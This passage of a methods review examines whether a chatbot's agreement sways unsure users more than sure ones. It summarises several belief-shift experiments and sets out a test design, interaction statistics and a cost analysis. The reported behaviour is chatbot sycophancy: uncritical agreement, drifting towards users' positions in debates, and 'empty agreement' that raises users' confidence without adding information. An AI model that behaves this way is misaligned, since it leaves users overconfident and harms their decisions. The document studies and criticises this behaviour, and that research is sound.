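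### A slider from 0 to 100

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing this question. Each of the 304 American participants rated 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half controversial opinions from Reddit. They used a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), read a short AI-written response, and then rated the statement again.

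For opinions, the AI took the participant's side half the time and the opposite side otherwise. For factual claims, it always gave the correct answer, so it agreed with participants whenever they were right, which was 63.3% of the time.

The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's position:

belief shift = *a* × (position after − position before)

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if the AI opposes it. Suppose Ruth puts herself at 60 on the statement "people should quit jobs they dislike". If the AI supports the statement and she moves to 70, her belief shift is 10. If the AI opposes it and she moves to 45, her belief shift is −1 × (45 − 60), or 15, and she has also changed sides.

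Wu and colleagues sorted the responses into five categories.

| Category | What the participant did | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Held the same view more strongly after the AI agreed | 28.7% |
| Flip | Changed to the AI's side after it disagreed | 21.0% |
| Weakening | Held the same view less strongly after the AI disagreed | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | Left the slider where it was | 22.1% |
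| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

Across both tasks, the AI agreed with people about 57% of the time, so agreement strengthened their views in only about half of those cases. In the other half, people's views stayed the same or moved away from the AI's.

Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of trials. They moved away from its actual position in 75% of those trials, compared with 13% of the others. People who began with weaker beliefs were more likely both to misread the AI and to move away from it. Someone with a weakly held view might therefore sometimes move away from an AI that agrees with them because they miss the agreement.

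Wu and colleagues counted a belief as strong if it was more than 25 points from the middle of the scale. Weak beliefs shifted more in both tasks. The AI's tone also made more difference to people with weak beliefs, who moved most when the AI sounded neither hesitant nor emphatic. The researchers suggest that people with less conviction may be more susceptible to AI influence.

### Agreement and disagreement in one average

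The comparison combines trials where the AI agreed with trials where it disagreed, and disagreement seems to have caused most of the change in views. The comparison therefore may not show that agreement affects Ruth more than Colin.

In the researchers' regression, people shifted about 25 points less when they thought the AI agreed with them than when they thought it disagreed. The average shift across all trials was about 13 points. Given how often the AI agreed, these figures imply a shift of roughly 2 points after agreement and 27 after disagreement. These estimates are approximate because the regression also adjusts for other variables, but the gap is large. The comparison of weak and strong beliefs therefore mostly measures how people respond when the AI disagrees with them.

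The combined average could even hide the opposite pattern for agreement. Suppose agreement shifts weak beliefs by 1 point and strong beliefs by 3, while disagreement shifts weak beliefs by 35 points and strong beliefs by 19. If the two are equally common, weak beliefs shift by 18 points on average and strong beliefs by 11, so weak beliefs seem easier to move even though agreement moved strong beliefs three times as far. The regression wouldn't reveal this, because it estimates a single effect of initial strength for both.

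Another problem is that agreement can raise Colin by at most 5 points if he starts at 95, while Ruth has 40 points of room at 60. Even away from the ends of the scale, Ruth will move more points than Colin if both give the AI the same weight, whether it agrees or disagrees. With a likelihood ratio of 3, disagreement moves Ruth 27 points and Colin 9.

The slider also measured different things in the two tasks. For a factual claim, its position was a probability, so the distance from 50 showed how certain someone was. For an opinion, its position showed how strongly someone agreed, which is closer to extremity than to certainty.

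This matters because the researchers randomised agreement only for opinions, where the slider doesn't measure certainty. The slider does measure certainty in the factual task, but there the AI agreed only with people who were right. Those people may have had better reasons for their answers than the people the AI contradicted, which could affect how they responded to it.

Participants also couldn't leave the slider at 50, because the researchers wanted them to take a side. Someone without a view had to choose a number such as 49 or 51, so the "weak" group includes both people with no view and people like Ruth.

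Some of these problems may be fixable with the existing data. Wu and colleagues say their data and analysis code are in the paper's supplementary material. Calculating belief shift requires both slider positions and the AI's stance on every trial, so the files should allow other researchers to analyse the agreement trials alone, of which there should be about 1,800 in the opinion task.

Such an analysis could show whether agreement moved mild opinions further than extreme ones, but not whether certainty caused any difference. It also couldn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of answering twice, because participants saw an AI response on every trial.

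### When the AI argues its own case

Other experiments concern persuasion, so they bear on agreement only indirectly, although some participants happened to hold the AI's position already.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 336 Americans to rate on an eight-point scale whether the US should cut or raise defence spending. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral, and gave a second rating. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that moderates seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them.

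The ratings support that conclusion less strongly. The table shows how many people moved in the direction each chatbot argued for, and how many moved in that direction after talking to the neutral chatbot.

| | Lowered their rating after the case for cuts | Lowered it after a neutral chat | Raised their rating after the case for increases | Raised it after a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 35% | 13% | 37% | 13% |
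| Moderates | 44% | 11% | 40% | 32% |
| Conservatives | 23% | 17% | 48% | 26% |

Averaged across the two persuasive chatbots, the increase over the neutral one was 23 percentage points for liberals, 21 for moderates and 14 for conservatives. Moderates don't stand out, and each chatbot had only 18 to 20 of them, so one person changes a percentage by about five points. The researchers also classified how people's reasoning changed, and judged that 65% of moderates had resisted, compared with 49% of conservatives and 39% of liberals.

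The evidence of entrenchment is also weaker than it first appears. Of the 62 liberals who heard the case for higher spending, the researchers counted 32 as having become entrenched, but those 32 had kept the same rating. Only seven of the 62 lowered theirs. Among conservatives who heard the case for cuts, 12 of 35 raised their rating, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot.

The closest this experiment comes to testing agreement is when liberals hear the case for cuts or conservatives hear the case for increases. Both groups moved in the chatbot's direction about 22 percentage points more often than after a neutral chat, similar to the average for moderates. The effect on liberals may be an underestimate because many had already chosen the lowest rating and couldn't go lower.

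But political identity is a poor guide to what someone thinks about defence. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, 15 favoured low spending and didn't change their minds. If conservatives in the other groups were similar, many of those who heard the case for increases already disagreed with it. Political moderates aren't necessarily unsure either, since they may be certain that the defence budget is about right.

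### Ten minutes of conversation about feminism

The experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* measured opinions on the issue itself by asking 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The rest recorded a short statement of their own views, so everyone had to put their opinion into words.

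One version of the chatbot maintained that feminism had not gone far enough, and moved people 0.96 points towards that position compared with those who only recorded their views. Another version maintained that feminism had gone too far, and moved people 0.38 points the other way. A third version had no assigned position but moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The first version had more effect on people who disagreed with it. The regression implies that someone who started at 9 would move about 2 points, while someone who started at 1, and so already agreed, would hardly move. This suggests that hearing one's own opinion from an AI changes it very little, though a person at 1 has only one point left to move. The version with no assigned position showed a similar pattern. For the version that argued feminism had gone too far, the differences by starting opinion could have been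 due to chance.

People further from the AI's position often moved more. The researchers measured certainty only after the conversation, so their results don't show whether less certain people also moved more.

An AI model also classified each conversation as sycophantic or not, and sycophancy could include softening or avoiding disagreement. It classified all but about 40 of the 452 conversations as sycophantic. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change, but people in sycophantic conversations felt that the AI's arguments were closer to their own beliefs.

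Opposite movements can cancel out in an average, but the researchers also tested whether the association depended on people's initial opinions. If sycophancy made those opinions more extreme, people who started far apart should have ended up further apart. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, though this could easily be due to chance. Because the researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random and few conversations lacked it, this is only weak evidence against such an effect.

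### Conversations that drift towards agreement

A chatbot that starts by disagreeing may stop doing so in a longer chat. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated the topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that started on the opposite side. Others read a fixed statement opposing their view and could look up more information.

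Opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale among people who debated a standard chatbot and by 0.75 points among those who read the statement. The difference could easily be due to chance. These averages count movement in either direction, so they don't mean that people generally moved towards the opposing view.

The chatbot's position moved by 1.19 points on average, more than people's opinions did, and the gap between the two sides shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71. A version that had personal information about the user moved by 1.48 points, but people's opinions again changed little more than they did after reading the statement.

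A researcher who classified these conversations by how they began would call them disagreements, although many ended much closer to agreement. That shift could complicate any comparison between Ruth and Colin, because Colin may win more concessions if he argues more firmly. His certainty could then affect both how much agreement he gets and how he responds to it. Jiang and colleagues recorded participants' confidence before and after, which could help test this idea, but their main analysis doesn't compare sure and unsure people.

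Strongly held beliefs can change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot give people counterarguments tailored to the conspiracy theories they believed. Wise and colleagues cite the work as showing that such conversations can reduce belief even among the most devoted believers. Those people had plenty of room to become less convinced, and may never have heard a detailed reply to their own reasons. When a chatbot agrees with Colin, he has little room to become more convinced, and perhaps hears few reasons he hasn't already considered.

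### How little agreement may move either of them

These experiments give some support to the idea that an AI shifts weakly held views more than strongly held ones when it argues against them, at least in percentage points. They don't establish that its agreement does the same. The few results that come close to isolating agreement suggest small shifts, of roughly 2 points on the slider used by Wu and colleagues and almost none among people who already shared the chatbot's view of feminism.

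If agreement usually moves people so little, the difference between Ruth and Colin after one short reply may also be small in percentage points. The slider may be too coarse to measure it. Suppose agreement takes Ruth from 60 to 64 and Colin from 95 to 96. Colin's gain is larger in log-odds, but it is only one step on the slider, and a smaller gain might not show up.

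## How to design a test that can answer the question

Most parts of a good test already exist in separate experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded which way people leaned and had them make some decisions without a chat. Wu and colleagues checked whether people had noticed which side the AI was on. A test of whether agreement affects undecided users more than decided ones would combine these features with a measure of how sure people were beforehand.

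The test also needs a decision for people to make. Researchers can't responsibly have a chatbot tell randomly chosen people to quit their jobs, so the stakes have to be lower. A good choice is something participants are already deciding, such as whether to sign up for an evening course, because some of them will have been sure about it for weeks. Their certainty is probably more like Colin's than confidence in a guess about a house price would be. Several different decisions are better than one, and researchers should pick them before seeing any data. Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from an earlier study, so they couldn't favour ones that were likely to produce an effect.

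### What to ask before the chat

Participants first say which way they lean, and "no lean" has to be one of the answers. To measure persuasion, researchers should put people who choose "no lean" in a separate group, where the chatbot argues for a randomly chosen side.

Everyone else answers three more questions.

| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Certainty | How likely is it, from 50% to 100%, that the option you lean towards is right for you? |
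| Extremity | How much better would it be than the other option? |
| Ambivalence | How mixed are your feelings about it? |

The third question asks about "mixed" feelings because that wording worked better than "torn" in the survey of Florida voters.

Asking people for their views before they talk to the chatbot could change how they respond to it. Someone who has just entered 95% may feel bound to defend that number. In political survey experiments, this risk seems small. According to *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking about an outcome before the treatment made the estimated effect much more precise without biasing it. The newer paper partially replicated that study with six classic experiments and 13,163 American adults, and recommends the approach for most such research.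 But people in survey experiments don't usually discuss their answers with a chatbot afterward.

Researchers could ask the questions a week before the chat, mixed in with questions on other subjects. They could also skip the certainty question for a random group of participants. If agreement has the same average effect on that group as on everyone else, the question probably had little effect on the results. Asking about certainty only after the chat would not work, because the AI's reply may already have changed it.

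Ruth has to tell a chatbot which way she leans before it can agree with her, so some commitment is unavoidable. But researchers needn't add to it. When Wu and colleagues asked people for a second rating, they marked each person's first rating on the slider, which may have encouraged some people to stay close to it.

### Measuring certainty or creating it

If researchers only measure certainty, they may find that agreement affects sure people differently but not learn whether certainty is the reason. Colin may also know more about the course or use chatbots more often, and either could explain the difference.

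Rohrer and Arslan (2021) use simulated data on a stress-reduction programme to show how misleading this can be. The programme seemed to help neurotic people more, with each extra point of neuroticism adding 0.38 points to its benefit. Adjusting for gender reduced that figure only to 0.33. When the model also allowed the programme's effect to differ between men and women, the figure fell to −0.02, because the programme was more effective for women, who were also more neurotic on average.

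So the analysis has to let the effect of agreement vary with ambivalence and with knowledge of the subject, not just adjust for them. Even then, some other difference between sure and unsure people could explain the result. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2017) examines when researchers can conclude that changing the moderator (here, how sure people are) would change the effect.

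If each participant makes several decisions, researchers can compare how the same person responds to AI agreement when undecided and when decided. For example, a participant may be unsure about a course but certain about which phone to buy. This comparison controls for differences in temperament between people, but not for differences between the decisions themselves, such as choosing a course and choosing a phone.

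The alternative is to make randomly chosen people more certain. Telling them that most others share their view would probably work, but that is already a form of agreement. A task that primes feelings of confidence or doubt, like the one in the amplification experiments, avoids this problem. But the effect may be small. In the experiment with moving dots, the manipulation raised confidence by only 2.4 percentage points, while Ruth and Colin differ by 35 points.

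The better approach depends on what the result is for. A company that wants to know which users its chatbot sways only needs to measure certainty. Rohrer and Arslan make a similar point about medicine, where knowing which patients benefit most can help plan treatment, whatever the reason for the difference. A psychologist who thinks certainty itself protects people has to manipulate it to test that. Measuring first makes sense because a manipulation that barely changes certainty would need a far larger sample to show an effect.

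### Four conditions

For each decision, a computer randomly assigns the participant to a chatbot that agrees, a chatbot that gives balanced information and no verdict, a chatbot that disagrees, or no chat. It should assign sure and unsure participants separately, so that both groups are spread evenly across the conditions.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agreement and balanced information | The effect of hearing "you're right" |
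| Disagreement and balanced information | The effect of hearing "you're wrong" |
| Balanced information and no chat | The effect of discussing the decision and learning about it |

The first comparison matters most here. The chatbot should give the same reasons in all three kinds of chat, perhaps three for the course and three against, to isolate the effect of its verdict. This makes the agreement somewhat artificial, since one-sided reasons seem to have produced much of the effect in earlier experiments. Researchers who want to study agreement as it usually occurs could add a fifth condition in which the chatbot agrees and gives mostly supportive reasons.

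Warmth is harder to hold constant. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed an eight-item questionnaire that could help. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Their answers fell into three groups:

- *Uncritical agreement* covers whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed, or questioned assumptions.
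- *Obsequiousness* covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- *Excitement* covers enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

Before the main experiment, people who don't know its purpose could rate sample chats on this scale. The agreeing and balanced versions should differ in uncritical agreement but score similarly on the scale's other two measures. The conversations that Rehani and colleagues used wouldn't work, because the highly sycophantic chatbots scored higher on all three. A perfect match may be impossible because the three scores tended to rise together, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.62. Readers may therefore see an agreeing chatbot as eager to please even if it writes flatly.

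The chatbot also has to keep to its assigned position. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, it drifted towards the user's view. Short conversations should limit this. Giving participants a fixed opening message would stop the chatbot from learning at the start how sure each person is and adapting its reply. Conlon and Schwardmann let participants edit theirs. If the chatbot drifts anyway, researchers should still compare people by the condition they were assigned to. Otherwise, a decided person who got a disagreeing chatbot to give in would count as someone it had agreed with.

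### Checking that people noticed

People sometimes misread which side the AI is on. When Wu and colleagues re-sorted their trials by the side people *thought* the AI had taken, the share in which people moved against the AI fell from 19.3% to 12.2%, and the share in which agreement strengthened a view rose from 28.7% to 32.6%.

A new test should also ask people which side the AI took, with "it took no side" as a possible answer. Cheng and colleagues found that people often take neutral replies as implied support. If many people in the balanced condition feel that the chatbot backed them, the comparison will understate the effect of agreement. It is better to ask after the final ratings, so that the question doesn't draw attention to the chatbot's opinion before people give them.

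The main analysis should include everyone, even participants who misidentified the chatbot's position, and report how often undecided and decided participants made that mistake. Less certain people make it more often, so excluding those who did would remove more undecided participants than decided ones and distort the comparison.

Those error rates can also create a difference between the groups. Suppose agreement raises belief by 10 points in everyone who notices it and has no effect on anyone else. If 15% of undecided people and 5% of decided people miss it, the average effect is 8.5 points for undecided people and 9.5 for decided people. Decided people would seem slightly more responsive only because more of them noticed the agreement.

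### What to measure afterwards

After the chat, participants answer the certainty question again about the option they first leaned towards. They can now use the whole scale from 0% to 100%, because some will have changed their minds. They separately rate how sure they are of the option they now prefer.

Participants then make a choice with consequences. For example, researchers might offer a voucher that covers part of a course fee and record who uses it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people dividing money between savings and a stock fund would receive the value of their investment a year later.

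Before participants make their final choice, the experimenter can offer them reviews of the course or a conversation with a former student. Recording who accepts, and whether they look for praise or complaints, would show whether the AI's agreement changes how people seek other opinions, as when it leads Colin not to ring his friend.

Researchers should repeat the questions several weeks later, when a shift may have faded. They could then give each person an argument against their choice, to test the prediction that extra certainty makes a one-sided view harder to change. The comparison groups need the same follow-up, since people's views also drift without a chatbot.

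Some participants won't return for a follow-up. Batista and Griffiths lost 45 of their 557 participants before the final confidence rating, even though their study had no later follow-up. If undecided people who heard disagreement are the most likely to leave, the results from those who remain will be misleading, so researchers should report dropouts for each condition and level of certainty.

With this many outcomes, one of them could easily show a difference by chance. The choice of outcome also matters when an effect is real. In Naveed and Fain's study, the accuracy-first chatbot had a detectable effect on which way opinions moved, even after correction for the number of outcomes tested, but not on how often they changed. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome in advance. For this question, it should be participants' rating, immediately after the chat, of how likely it is that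 their first lean was right.

### One dataset with two answers

Suppose the experiment produces these averages.

| | Before | After agreement | After balanced information | Effect in points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 56% | 70% | 60% | 10 | 0.44 |
| Decided | 92% | 96% | 91% | 5 | 0.86 |

Agreement had twice as much effect on undecided people in percentage points, but about half as much in log-odds. For undecided people, the odds were 2.33 after agreement and 1.5 after balanced information. Dividing one by the other gives 1.56, which has a logarithm of 0.44. For decided people, the odds were 24 and 10.1, which gives a ratio of 2.37 and a logarithm of 0.86. (This treats everyone in a group as having given the average answer. With real data, researchers would convert each person's answer before averaging.)

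The usual way to analyse such results is a regression with an *interaction term*, which allows the effect of agreement to depend on certainty:

change in belief = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *A* + *b*₂ × *D* + *b*₃ × *A* × *D*

*A* is 1 if the chatbot agreed and 0 if it gave balanced information. *D* is 1 for decided people and 0 for undecided people.

| Coefficient | What it measures | In points | In log-odds |
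|---|---|---|---|
| *b*₀ | How far undecided people moved after balanced information | +4 | +0.16 |
| *b*₁ | The effect of agreement on undecided people | +10 | +0.44 |
| *b*₂ | How much further decided people moved than undecided people after balanced information | −5 | −0.29 |
| *b*₃ | How much larger the effect of agreement was for decided people | −5 | +0.42 |

The answer to the question is *b*₃, the term missing from the regression by Wu and colleagues. Here it is negative when measured in points and positive when measured in log-odds.

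The average effect of agreement is 7.5 points in this example, and it is easy to mistake *b*₁ for it. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, recommends coding both variables as −0.5 and 0.5, which makes *b*₁ the average effect and leaves *b*₃ unchanged. A reader's comment under the post describes a hospital study that made this mistake. The results suggested that leadership improved learning from safety incidents in small hospitals and had roughly no effect in large ones, but the researchers concluded that leadership mattered in general.

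The analysis should use each person's exact certainty, because splitting people into decided and undecided groups discards information. It should also allow for a curve, in case agreement affects people who are 75% certain more than those who are 55% or 95% certain. Further interaction terms would test whether the effect of agreement also depends on how extreme or ambivalent a person's views are. Since each person makes several decisions, the model also has to account for people who shift a lot whatever the chatbot says, and for decisions on which everyone shifts a lot.

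### Choosing the scale and the rule in advance

Rohrer and Arslan describe a similar reversal in simulated data about a company that wants fewer employees to quit. A mentoring programme cut the resignation rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The effect was larger for on-site workers in percentage points but larger for remote workers in log-odds. They say the right scale depends on the decision. If the company can't afford to mentor everyone and wants to keep as many staff as possible, it should use percentage points and mentor people on site.

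Log-odds are the natural main scale for this test because the question is whether people like Ruth give agreement more weight. Researchers should also report percentage points, which better indicate how many users might make a different choice.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists that conclusions about interactions can depend on how a measured probability relates to the mental process behind it. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that most experimental psychologists still didn't know about the problem 33 years later. They also explain that stretching or squeezing a scale can't remove an interaction in which the lines on a graph cross. The lines would cross here if agreement made undecided people surer but decided people less sure, perhaps because flattery put them off. In the invented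 data, agreement makes both groups surer, so the result depends on the scale.

Researchers also have to set the rule for interpreting *b*₃ before they collect the data. One of Batista and Griffiths's preregistered predictions was that confirming feedback would raise confidence by a "similar or greater" amount than the default chatbot. A prediction like that needs a definition of "similar", or almost any result could fit.

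Researchers might decide that a difference smaller than 0.2 in log-odds (about 5 percentage points near 50%) is too small to matter. They would then calculate a 95% confidence interval for *b*₃, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

- If the whole interval is below −0.2, agreement affects undecided people more.
- If it is all above 0.2, agreement affects decided people more.
- If it lies between −0.2 and 0.2, prior certainty makes little difference.
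- Any other interval leaves the question open.

In the last case, the right response is to collect more data in a new study. Rewriting the rule would defeat its purpose.

### Patterns that could mislead

*Ceiling effects* occur when people have no room left to move up the scale. Suppose agreement makes everyone one point surer on a scale from 1 to 7. Undecided people at 4 move to 5. Half of the decided people move from 6 to 7, but the other half are already at 7 and stay there. The average gain among decided people is therefore half a point, so agreement seems to affect them less.

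A ceiling effect shows up in the data as a cluster of answers at the top of the scale. Rohrer and Arslan simulated a false interaction caused by this effect and removed it by treating each top answer as "at least this high" instead of as an exact value. Researchers can also check whether the result changes when they leave out people who were at the top before the chat.

Log-odds reduce the problem of limited room but make extreme answers harder to handle. An answer of 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to decide in advance how to count it, perhaps as 99.5%. Log-odds also magnify small inaccuracies near the top of the scale. Moving from 96% to 97% adds 0.30 to the log-odds, about seven times as much as moving from 60% to 61%. If decided people round their answers carelessly, their results will be very noisy. Domingue et al. (2022) examine the wider problem that interaction results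 can be wrong when a statistical model doesn't suit the way researchers measured the outcome.

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency for unusually high or low answers to be followed by answers closer to the average. Some people who say 92% are having a confident day and would say less tomorrow. If two ratings from the same people correlate at 0.7 and have the same spread, a group that scores 20 points above average the first time will score about 14 points above average the second time.

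Drift shows up when the two groups move towards each other even though the AI hasn't agreed with them. In the invented data, undecided people rose from 56% to 60% after balanced information, and decided people slipped from 92% to 91%. Without a comparison group, a researcher would report that agreement produced gains of 14 points for undecided people and 4 for decided people, instead of 10 and 5. Random assignment solves this because the drift affects both conditions equally.

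A test may put some decided users in the undecided group, and vice versa. If the true effects are 10 and 5 points and a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other, the measured effects will be 9 and 6 points, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 3. Asking about certainty twice before the chat and averaging the answers would reduce these errors.

*Demand effects* occur when participants work out what the researchers expect and provide it. Undecided people may do this more readily because they have less opinion to defend, which would make them seem more easily swayed by agreement than they are. One sign would be that ratings rise but voucher use and reading habits stay the same. Another would be a larger effect among people who correctly guess the study's purpose. Neither is conclusive, because agreement could change beliefs without changing behaviour, and people who guess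 the purpose may simply be more attentive.

Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that chatbots might differ in conversational style, but not that some were more sycophantic. Researchers could also test for demand effects by randomly assigning participants to two groups, telling one that the researchers expect ratings to rise and the other that the researchers expect ratings to fall. If the two groups give similar ratings, demand effects are probably small.

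### How many people it takes

Detecting that agreement affects people takes far fewer participants than detecting that it affects some people more than others. Gelman explains why by considering an experiment with *N* people, half of them decided, in which half of each group hear agreement. If individual changes have a standard deviation of σ, the *standard error*, or typical size of the chance error, is 2σ/√*N* for the average effect. It is twice as large, 4σ/√*N*, for the difference in effect between decided and undecided people, because that difference is calculated from four averages, each based on only a quarter of the participants.

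The difference in effect between undecided and decided users is also usually smaller than the average effect. If it is half the size and has twice the standard error, the ratio of the difference to its standard error is a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 16 times as many participants to detect the difference as reliably as the average effect.

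In the invented data, the average effect is 7.5 points and the difference is 5. The difference is three times harder to detect, so researchers need nine times as many people to detect it. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points.

| What researchers want to detect | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on undecided people, recruiting only them | 10 points | 125 |
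| Average effect on both groups | 7.5 points | 220 |
| Difference between the groups | 5 points | 2,000 |
| The same difference with a fifth of each group misplaced | 3 points | 5,600 |

These figures cover only the agreement and balanced conditions. Adding equally large groups for disagreement and no chat doubles the last three.

An experiment with 220 people would have about a 15% chance of detecting the 5-point difference. A statistically significant result can also exaggerate the difference, because in a study that small only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. In Gelman's example, where the chance of detection is 10%, significant estimates are on average more than three times the true effect.

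The test needs fewer people if certainty makes a bigger difference. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, shows how much larger each group in a two-group experiment must be when researchers add a moderator, such as certainty. If the moderator eliminates the effect, each group must be twice as large. If it reduces the effect by 70%, each must be four times as large, so an experiment with 100 people in two groups becomes one with 800 people in four.

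Many psychology studies fall well short of such numbers. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 recent studies and found that their median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%. It also tested ways to raise that chance without recruiting more people. Predicting the direction of the result in advance raised it by 21%, but that would be unwise here because there are good arguments for either direction. Using a mixed design, in which each person experiences more than one condition, raised it by 75%.

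The test needs participants who vary widely in how sure they are. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a neuroscience unit in Cambridge, notes that narrowing the range of one variable makes an interaction harder to detect. Even a large sample would therefore be a poor one if almost everyone in it were 70–80% sure. *Tutorial: Power Analyses for Interaction Effects in Cross-Sectional Regressions* introduces free software that calculates the chance of detecting an interaction with a continuous moderator, such as certainty, and allows for unreliable answers.

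Simulation is another way to choose a sample size, and it suits experiments in which each person makes several decisions. Wu and colleagues ran a pilot with 57 people, simulated larger versions of it, and concluded that 300 participants would be enough to test the effects of how detailed and confident the AI's replies were. But they chose the effect sizes themselves, and a test of prior certainty would need its own pilot.

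Even the largest of these chatbot experiments was too small to reliably detect a modest difference in the chatbot's effect on sure and unsure people. Conlon and Schwardmann collected about 15,000 decisions and estimated that the default chatbot drew the two sides together by 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. If they had also recorded certainty and used it to divide the decisions into equal halves, the difference in effect between the halves would have had a standard error of about 0.07. They could then have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, which is almost as large as the average effect.

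## How much a model should affirm users who are more or less sure

The experiments so far don't settle whether agreement moves Ruth more than Colin, but a company that trains a chatbot still has to decide how it should answer each of them. There are reasonable arguments for at least four policies:

- *Judge the merits.* The model assesses the case for quitting and gives the same verdict however sure the user is.
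- *Protect the undecided.* The model takes more care before agreeing with Ruth, because a small push could settle her choice.
- *Protect the decided.* The model takes more care before agreeing with Colin, because agreement could harden a view that later disagreement may not loosen.
- *Reassure.* The model freely reassures someone who has already made a sound decision, because reassurance has value and the decision was theirs to make.

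Suppose Ruth is unsure whether to quit and Colin has decided to. They have the same reasons for quitting, which are good but not overwhelming. A model that judges the merits tells both that leaving looks slightly better. A model that protects the undecided tells Colin this but gives Ruth only the considerations on each side. A model that protects the decided does the reverse. A reassuring model tells Colin that he has chosen well and doesn't reopen the question.

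### What empty agreement costs

Which users need more protection depends partly on how much uninformative agreement harms them. Suppose a chatbot agrees with everyone, so its agreement carries no information, but users treat it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Ruth's confidence rises from 55% to 78.6% and Colin's from 95% to 98.3%, as in the earlier calculation.

*Squared error* is a standard measure of how inaccurate a belief is. When Ruth is 55% sure that quitting is right, her error is 0.45 if she is right and 0.55 if she is wrong, or 0.2025 and 0.3025 when squared. Suppose she is *well calibrated*, meaning that she is right 55% of the time when she is 55% sure. Her average squared error is then 0.2475. If the chatbot raises her confidence to 78.6% without giving her any new information, she is still right only 55% of the time, and her average squared error rises to 0.3031.

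For people who hold a belief with probability *p* and are right a share *q* of the time, the general formula is:

average squared error = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Empty agreement can't change *q*. It does its damage through the second term, by pushing people's confidence further from how often they are right.

| | Belief before | Belief after | How often they are right | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
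| Undecided, well calibrated | 55% | 78.6% | 55% | 0.056 |
| Decided, well calibrated | 95% | 98.3% | 95% | 0.001 |
| Decided, overconfident | 95% | 98.3% | 60% | 0.024 |

Ruth loses about 50 times as much accuracy as Colin if he is well calibrated, but only 2.3 times as much if he is overconfident. The first ratio seems a strong argument for protecting the undecided. But if a chatbot has more than 2.3 overconfident users for every undecided one, the overconfident lose more accuracy in total. Well-calibrated decided users would have to outnumber the undecided by more than about 50 to 1 to lose more in total.

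Squared error doesn't account for what people do with their beliefs. It effectively averages over every confidence level at which someone might act, but real decisions have particular thresholds and consequences.

Suppose Ruth gains £3,000 if resigning is right and loses £7,000 if it's wrong. She should resign only if she is more than 70% sure. The chatbot's agreement raises her confidence above 70%, but she is right only 55% of the time, so she loses £1,500 on average by resigning.

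Colin is going to resign anyway, but he plans to ring the friend who used to work for his prospective employer. Suppose the call would certainly reveal any problem, he would pay £200 to avoid making it, and an undiscovered problem would cost him £7,000. If he is 95% sure there is no problem, ruling one out seems worth £350, so he rings. If he is 98.3% sure, it seems worth only about £120, so he doesn't.

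| | What the agreement leads to | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | She resigns | £1,500 |
| Ruth, if a mistake would cost only £4,000 | She resigns | £150 |
| Colin, if he is right 95% of the time | He skips the call | £150 |
| Colin, if he is right 60% of the time | He skips the call | £2,600 |

An overconfident Colin now loses more than Ruth. How easily a decision can be reversed matters about as much as overconfidence. If Ruth's employer would take her back, a mistake might cost her £4,000 instead of £7,000, which alone would remove nine tenths of her loss. If a mistake cost her only £3,000, she would be right to resign at 55%, and the chatbot's agreement would not harm her.

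Whether a rule should protect undecided or decided users depends on the user's situation. Protecting undecided users suits people who are about to do something they can't undo, while protecting decided users suits people who are overconfident and have one check left to make.

### What an honest verdict is worth

Those losses come from agreement that carries no information. A model should do better if its agreement depends on the merits of the case rather than on the person.

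Suppose the model agrees with 90% of users who are right and 30% of those who are wrong, so its agreement does have a likelihood ratio of 3. It tells everyone else that they are wrong, which should divide their odds of being right by 7, lowering Ruth's confidence from 55% to 14.9% and Colin's from 95% to 73.1%. The table shows how much accuracy users gain on average if they take both agreement and disagreement seriously, and if they accept agreement but ignore disagreement.

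| | Empty agreement | Honest verdicts, both heeded | Honest verdicts, disagreement ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, well calibrated | −0.056 | +0.095 | +0.035 |
| Decided, well calibrated | −0.001 | +0.007 | +0.001 |
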